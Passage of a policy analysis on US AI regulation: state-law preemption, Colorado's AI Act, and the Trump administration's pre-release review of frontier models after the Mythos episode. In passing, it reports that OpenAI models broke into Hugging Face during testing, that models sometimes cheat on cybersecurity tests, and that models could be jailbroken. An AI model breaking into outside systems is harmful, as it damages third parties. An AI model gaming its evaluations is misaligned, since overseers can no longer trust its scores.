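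On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Chilson wants Congress to override those laws. Her proposal now has better prospects than his, because Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the president favours light regulation and could veto a strict bill. A compromise would probably impose some federal duties on developers in return for relief from state ones.

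The executive order has not stopped the states from regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were doing so more and more, but Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* counted 109 AI laws passed by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing them fell from 39 to 29, possibly because of federal pressure, though Brennen found no simple pattern by party or by the amount of BEAD money at stake. Legislators turned towards child safety and data centres, two subjects that, under the order, Washington should leave to the states.

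### What happened to Colorado's AI Act

Chilson and Smith's chief example of a bad state law was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which they called a regulation "that no one knows how to implement". It covered automated decisions with serious consequences for people, such as those about jobs, housing and insurance. Developers and deployers had a duty of care to reduce the risk that an algorithm would discriminate. Deployers had to document assessments of their systems' impact, and developers had to publish reports on their products' risks.

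Governor Jared Polis signed the bill "with reservations", according to The Dispatch's *The Lurking Dangers in State-Level AI Regulation*, and criticized it in detail at the time. He asked legislators to rework it and said he would prefer a federal framework. Legislators failed to agree on changes in 2025 and only postponed enforcement until June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, so the original duties never took effect.

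The new law mainly requires companies to give people notice. It also divides liability under existing anti-discrimination law between developers and deployers based on the system's intended use, according to the law firm FKKS (2026). EPIC complained that the rewrite dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

Colorado delayed its law for two years under a governor who wanted changes, which supports the complaint that the state had passed a law it did not know how to apply. The delay is weaker evidence for preemption, because Colorado changed the law without any act of Congress. The lawsuits and the threat to broadband money may have sped up the legislature's work, but it had been trying to amend the act before the executive order. Colorado's model also did not spread. No other state enacted a similar bill in 2025. Virginia's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it.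 Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination in 2026.

The act is also an awkward example for Chilson because it mostly regulated particular uses of AI, not models. His objection has to be that it was a broad rule set in advance.

### How large the patchwork is

Supporters of preemption usually cite the number of state AI bills. Thierer put it at more than 1,000 in September 2025, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads*. David Sacks, then leading AI policy at the White House, cited 1,200 in 2026 and said the states were going in fifty different directions.

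Most bills do not become law, however. Hayden (2026) answered Sacks by counting laws instead in *Patchwork or Consensus*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies. States enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI bills introduced in 2025, or 12%. Of the 276 AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025, only 33, also 12%, put specific duties on developers, deployers or both. Those 33 laws came from 12 states.

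MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 136 state AI laws, 26 of which put duties on private developers or deployers. With the last laws of the year included, the totals rose to 1,208 bills and 144 laws, 28 of which imposed such duties. So about one bill in 43 became a law of the kind that worries Chilson, and most of those laws were narrow. Nearly half of the 144 laws dealt with deepfakes. MultiState was also Chilson's source for his figure of 900 bills. It defines "AI-related" so broadly that its count includes bills on study committees, budget items and a right to compute, which Chilson supports.

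Counting bills therefore greatly exaggerates the patchwork. But counting laws does not settle the matter, because on the fume-hood argument one large state's law is enough to set the rule for the whole country. Thierer makes this point when he objects to California and New York doing so. His objection is different from the complaint about fifty conflicting laws, and in tension with it, because if every company follows California's rule everywhere, the rule may be too strict, but there is no patchwork.

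California and New York both require developers of frontier models to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents. Illinois has since passed a similar law that adds yearly outside audits, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer that complies with the Illinois law has probably done most of what the other two require. The main duties in California's law also apply only to large frontier developers, so the argument that small firms cannot afford to comply hardly applies to them. That argument was much stronger against Colorado's original act, which covered ordinary businesses that used AI to make decisions.

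State laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, have also turned out fairly similar. California and New York passed the first two in 2025, and 14 more states followed in the first half of 2026, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Most of the new laws build on the first two, requiring warnings that the chatbot is not human and measures against self-harm. They differ on age checks and parental supervision, so a national company still has to make some adjustments. But the result looks rather like emergent order, since nobody directed the states to copy one another.

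### Decentralization and a national rule

One of Chilson's six principles is to push decisions down, close to the important information, but a single federal rule seems to do the opposite. Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, makes this objection in terms Chilson might have used. He writes that "Parallel beats serial", because independent legislatures cover ground that one regulator never would. He wants Congress to set minimum standards for dangers such as national security threats and let the states go further. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) add that the states have shown they can act, while Congress seemingly cannot.

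Chilson again replies with his fume hood argument, that federalism depends on each state bearing the results of its own choices. He could add that the decentralization he values is among people and companies, and that an inventor facing fifty sets of detailed rules is no freer than one facing a single set. Decentralized order also needs some shared framework, and the Constitution's framers deliberately designed a national market without internal trade barriers. He can therefore defend emergent order and want one national rule without contradiction.

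The reply works better for some laws than for others. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so a state rule on training affects everybody. By contrast, a Maryland law bars health insurers from letting AI replace a doctor's judgment in treatment reviews. That law mostly affects insurance in Maryland, and if it works badly, other states can learn from the mistake.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* found that roughly three-quarters of the state bills it examined dealt with uses of AI rather than with how developers design or build models. It suggests that Congress could take over the rules on models and leave states to police fraud, discrimination and other misuse. It warns that a law's label can mislead, because a state fraud law that holds developers liable for their users' crimes would force them to redesign their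 models. Except for laws like that, this division would suit Chilson's preference for regulating uses, and it would leave most of the patchwork of state rules in place.

Broader preemption could also remove laws that Chilson likes. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, which came out of the state scheme he has praised, bans the sale of users' health information and requires the chatbots to disclose that they are not human. MultiState lists it among the 26 laws that impose duties on private companies. Chilson might answer that he asks Congress to preempt only "restrictive" laws, and that his testimony called some state bills "helpful and targeted". But officials in Washington would then have to separate the restrictive laws from the helpful ones, for fifty states and for uses of AI that nobody has yet thought of. They would face the same lack of knowledge that he criticizes in regulators.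 Trahan's floor would have a similar problem, since somebody would have to judge which state laws were more protective.

Spillover is also a reason for Congress to set the rules, but it doesn't justify light regulation. A strict federal law on developers that overrode state laws would prevent spillover as well as a moratorium would. Chilson's case for a permissive federal rule, rather than just a uniform one, therefore depends on his claim that officials know too little to write good rules for models. The break-ins during OpenAI's testing in 2026 weakened that claim for the most capable models.

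## Chilson on government review of AI models before release

Chilson opposes requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model, but he supports government testing that the developer agrees to. In 2024, under President Biden, he argued against compulsory reporting to the government. Two years later the Trump administration, whose AI policy he had called "pro-growth", began deciding who could use certain models, and voluntary review became hard to distinguish from compulsory review.

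### The testimony against Biden's order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Companies building or planning to build the largest general-purpose models had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training, how they protected it and who owned the models. They also had to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a system do harm. Companies with large enough computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

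In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) told a House subcommittee that the president had no power to impose the order's reporting duties. The order cited only the Defense Production Act as authority for them, a Korean War-era law that the government typically uses to make manufacturers fill its contracts first. Chilson argued that the act is meant to increase production, while reporting duties would discourage it. He added that making laws is Congress's job, and that Congress was already considering dozens of AI bills. The act is also an emergency power, but the order identified no emergency and set no end date.

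He also objected to the order's size. At nearly 20,000 words, it was the third longest in American history, and he counted 136 reports, rules and other products that it required from federal agencies. When Representative Gerald Connolly asked why the length bothered him, Chilson replied that the order "looks like legislation", according to the transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024).

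Much of what the order asked for was only guidance, but Chilson warned companies not to ignore it. He pointed out that the FTC often uses established best practices to judge whether a company that suffered a data breach acted unfairly. He thought courts might treat federal testing standards the same way in negligence cases.

At the hearing, Chilson said developers should not have to give the government all their test results. He feared that people would stop using AI tools to say things the government might not like. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution answered that the order was about accountability, not surveillance, and that Biden had turned to the Defense Production Act because Congress had not acted. Congress's inaction explains why Biden used the act but does not show that the act allowed it. Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, according to Platformer's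 *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration had also created an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In their March 2025 comment to the White House, Chilson and Smith proposed renaming it the AI Standards Institute, "depoliticizing" it and folding it back into NIST's general structure. They argued that a standards body loses authority if it also has to make controversial decisions that belong to elected officials. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but kept it as a distinct centre within NIST.

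By May 2026 CAISI had agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Chilson supported the idea, saying in Politico's *Why AI vetting is freaking people out* that companies "don't always have all of the context" about what the government knows of its adversaries. This is a concession from someone who usually argues that officials lack the knowledge that companies have. On foreign threats, the government may have information that companies lack, and voluntary testing lets a developer use it without giving officials a veto.

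### Mythos and the reports of May 2026

Anthropic did not release its Mythos model to the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The company gave it to roughly 50 companies so that defenders could get a head start on attackers. In April, Vice President JD Vance warned the heads of the largest AI companies that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, according to *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026).

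Anthropic then wanted to extend access to about 120 companies, but the White House opposed this on security grounds. One report said officials also worried about a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The company accepted the refusal, although it was unclear whether the White House had the legal power to stop the expansion.

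Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that Chilson thought the refusal did little harm in itself but set a worrying precedent. Chilson thinks arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour companies with connections. He likes case-by-case enforcement, but the FTC has to identify a legal standard and can lose in court, and Anthropic had neither protection.

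In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering vetting AI models before release. Chilson posted that it was "more likely that Disney disowns the sequel trilogy", meaning the unpopular later Star Wars films, and added that vetting would be a bad idea anyway. Mowshowitz thought some form of vetting was mostly a matter of time. That same week Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said future models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a drug before anyone can sell it. Chilson told the Wall Street Journal that copying this approach would upend Trump's own AI policy.

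Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, saying he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. The draft would have set up a voluntary review lasting up to 90 days. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) cited Chilson's observation that companies had recently released six models in three months, and doubted that CAISI had the staff and money to review models at that pace. They also granted that officials could use the process to favor certain companies, and that a voluntary scheme could become the template for a compulsory one. They still thought the drawbacks were worth accepting because of the cyber threat. They argued that without an order, the government would keep getting access through private deals with no stable rules.

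### What Chilson thought of the June order

Trump signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It tells agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The government helps to choose those partners. The order says that nothing in these provisions authorizes a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

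Chilson welcomed that last provision, though he noted that the leaked draft had contained it too. He thought that cutting the preview from 90 days to 30 gave developers more certainty. But he objected that the order set no firm deadline for the government to decide whether a model was subject to the preview, or to have its say on which trusted partners could get the model after the 30 days. Officials could use these gaps to favor some companies over others, or to give short-term security too much weight against innovation and growth. He still thought the order might improve on the informal decisions officials were already making, and he wanted Congress to watch it closely.

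Other critics of AI regulation were divided. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order imperfect but "a step in the right direction", according to Fortune (2026). Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, thought it was a mistake that prepared the ground for a licensing system. He pointed out that because the threshold was classified, most researchers would not know whether it covered the model they were training. He also asked what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer.

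Samuel Hammond, Ball's colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, worried less about licensing but wanted CAISI, a civilian body, in charge of the testing. Under his proposal, the NSA could build its own secret test and let developers submit models to it. Hammond warned that customers in Europe might trust American models less if a spy agency examined them first. His proposal would fit Chilson's idea of a standards body fairly well if CAISI only measured what models could do and left release decisions to somebody else.

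Chilson was right to focus on deadlines, and the order's other provisions make them more important. The promise not to create a licence applies only to the section on frontier models. A later section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so officials who want to stop a release can look for another law to use. That section also rules out any right to sue under the order, which leaves a developer waiting for an answer with no claim under it.

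### The June export controls and the unpublished framework

They used one ten days later, on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Fable 5 was a weaker version of Mythos that had briefly been the most powerful model widely available to consumers. Amazon and other companies had warned that people could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards, for malicious purposes.

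On June 26 the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos again but said nothing about Fable (Daring Fireball, *White House Grants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions*, 2026). All the selected users were American, although the original ban had also shut out people defending partner countries' networks (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Both models were available again by July 1.

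By then OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right, and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. The voluntary framework was due by August 1 (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). In November The Information reported that officials would not disclose its contents (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

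These events weaken Chilson's forecast but support his objections. Review before release arrived within a month of his Disney joke, and for GPT-5.6 it was called voluntary but largely was not. His complaint that informal power favours the well connected fits what happened in June fairly well. A foreign hospital had no way to get onto the list of trusted users, and a small American firm could not have known how to apply.

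Mowshowitz argues instead that opponents of regulation resisted even the groundwork for orderly review, so the government improvised badly when a dangerous model arrived. He grants that the thresholds in earlier bills may have been premature. Chilson did ask Congress to make the rules, but he and Smith wanted a law to limit developers' duties, not to prepare for a model like Mythos. A law passed in 2024 might well have set the wrong threshold and might not have stopped officials from also using export controls, but it could have given Anthropic a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal.

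### What laboratory tests can show

Chilson's main practical argument against required approval is that it would "create a false sense of security". He told Politico that a laboratory can test a model in only some of the settings where people will use it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that supports AI safety laws, agreed that developers need to keep monitoring and changing a model after its release.

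The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's validation but poorly in hospitals. Fable 5 also fits the argument, since the government acted on the model's weakness only after the public had it.

A laboratory can still discover a danger without foreseeing every use. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, which harmed that company but revealed what the models could do on their own. Axios concluded in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge before release.

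A test that finds no danger is much weaker evidence than one that does. The testers may have missed a method that an attacker later finds, and models sometimes cheat on cybersecurity tests, which makes their scores harder to interpret. An official who cleared a model based on one such result would have the false sense of security that Chilson warns about. His argument is a good reason not to treat a test as proof of safety, but it is no reason to ignore a test that finds danger. Since he supports voluntary testing, he presumably agrees. He has said less about what should happen if a developer gets an alarming result and wants to release the model anyway.

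Time and money also limit what testers can learn. Some told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model, and that larger tests were becoming too expensive to run. A 30-day preview would give them more time, if they were allowed to take part.

A check just before release may also come too late. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from how developers use models internally. Barriers to release would lengthen the time when only the developer has access to a model. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* similarly argues that tests before release do nothing to catch a model misbehaving during training. Toner's point supports Chilson's case against an approval rule, but it also supports oversight that starts earlier, which he would probably oppose even more.

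### How consistent Chilson has been

Chilson criticized Biden's order much more harshly than Trump's, and the differences between the orders justify some of that harshness. Biden's order made reporting compulsory and covered a huge range of software, while Trump's was voluntary and dealt mainly with cybersecurity. In both cases, he said Congress should write the rules. He also criticized the Trump administration over Mythos and the FDA comparison, so party loyalty doesn't explain his views well.

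His trust in the word "voluntary" is harder to reconcile with his 2024 testimony, in which he warned that guidance with no legal force tends to acquire some. Trump's order also gave officials a part in choosing who gets a model early, which Biden's reporting rules did not. In 2025 Chilson and Smith had asked Trump for "muscular executive action", including an exemption for federal contractors from some state AI laws. Chilson can reply that his testimony accepted that a president may direct federal agencies, but the exemption would have reached well beyond those agencies.

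The testimony's best legal point is still valid, because the Defense Production Act is a law about production, however dangerous models become. The same reasoning seems to apply to export controls that end up taking a product away from American customers. Chilson's claim that there was "no emergency here" was reasonable in March 2024, but it would be much harder to defend after the Hugging Face break-in.

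In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and renewed his call for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Chilson's main statement on such a ban is an earlier review in Reason of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which ran under a line calling the book "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress". He would presumably oppose the Sanders bill too, though he could not object that it bypassed Congress.
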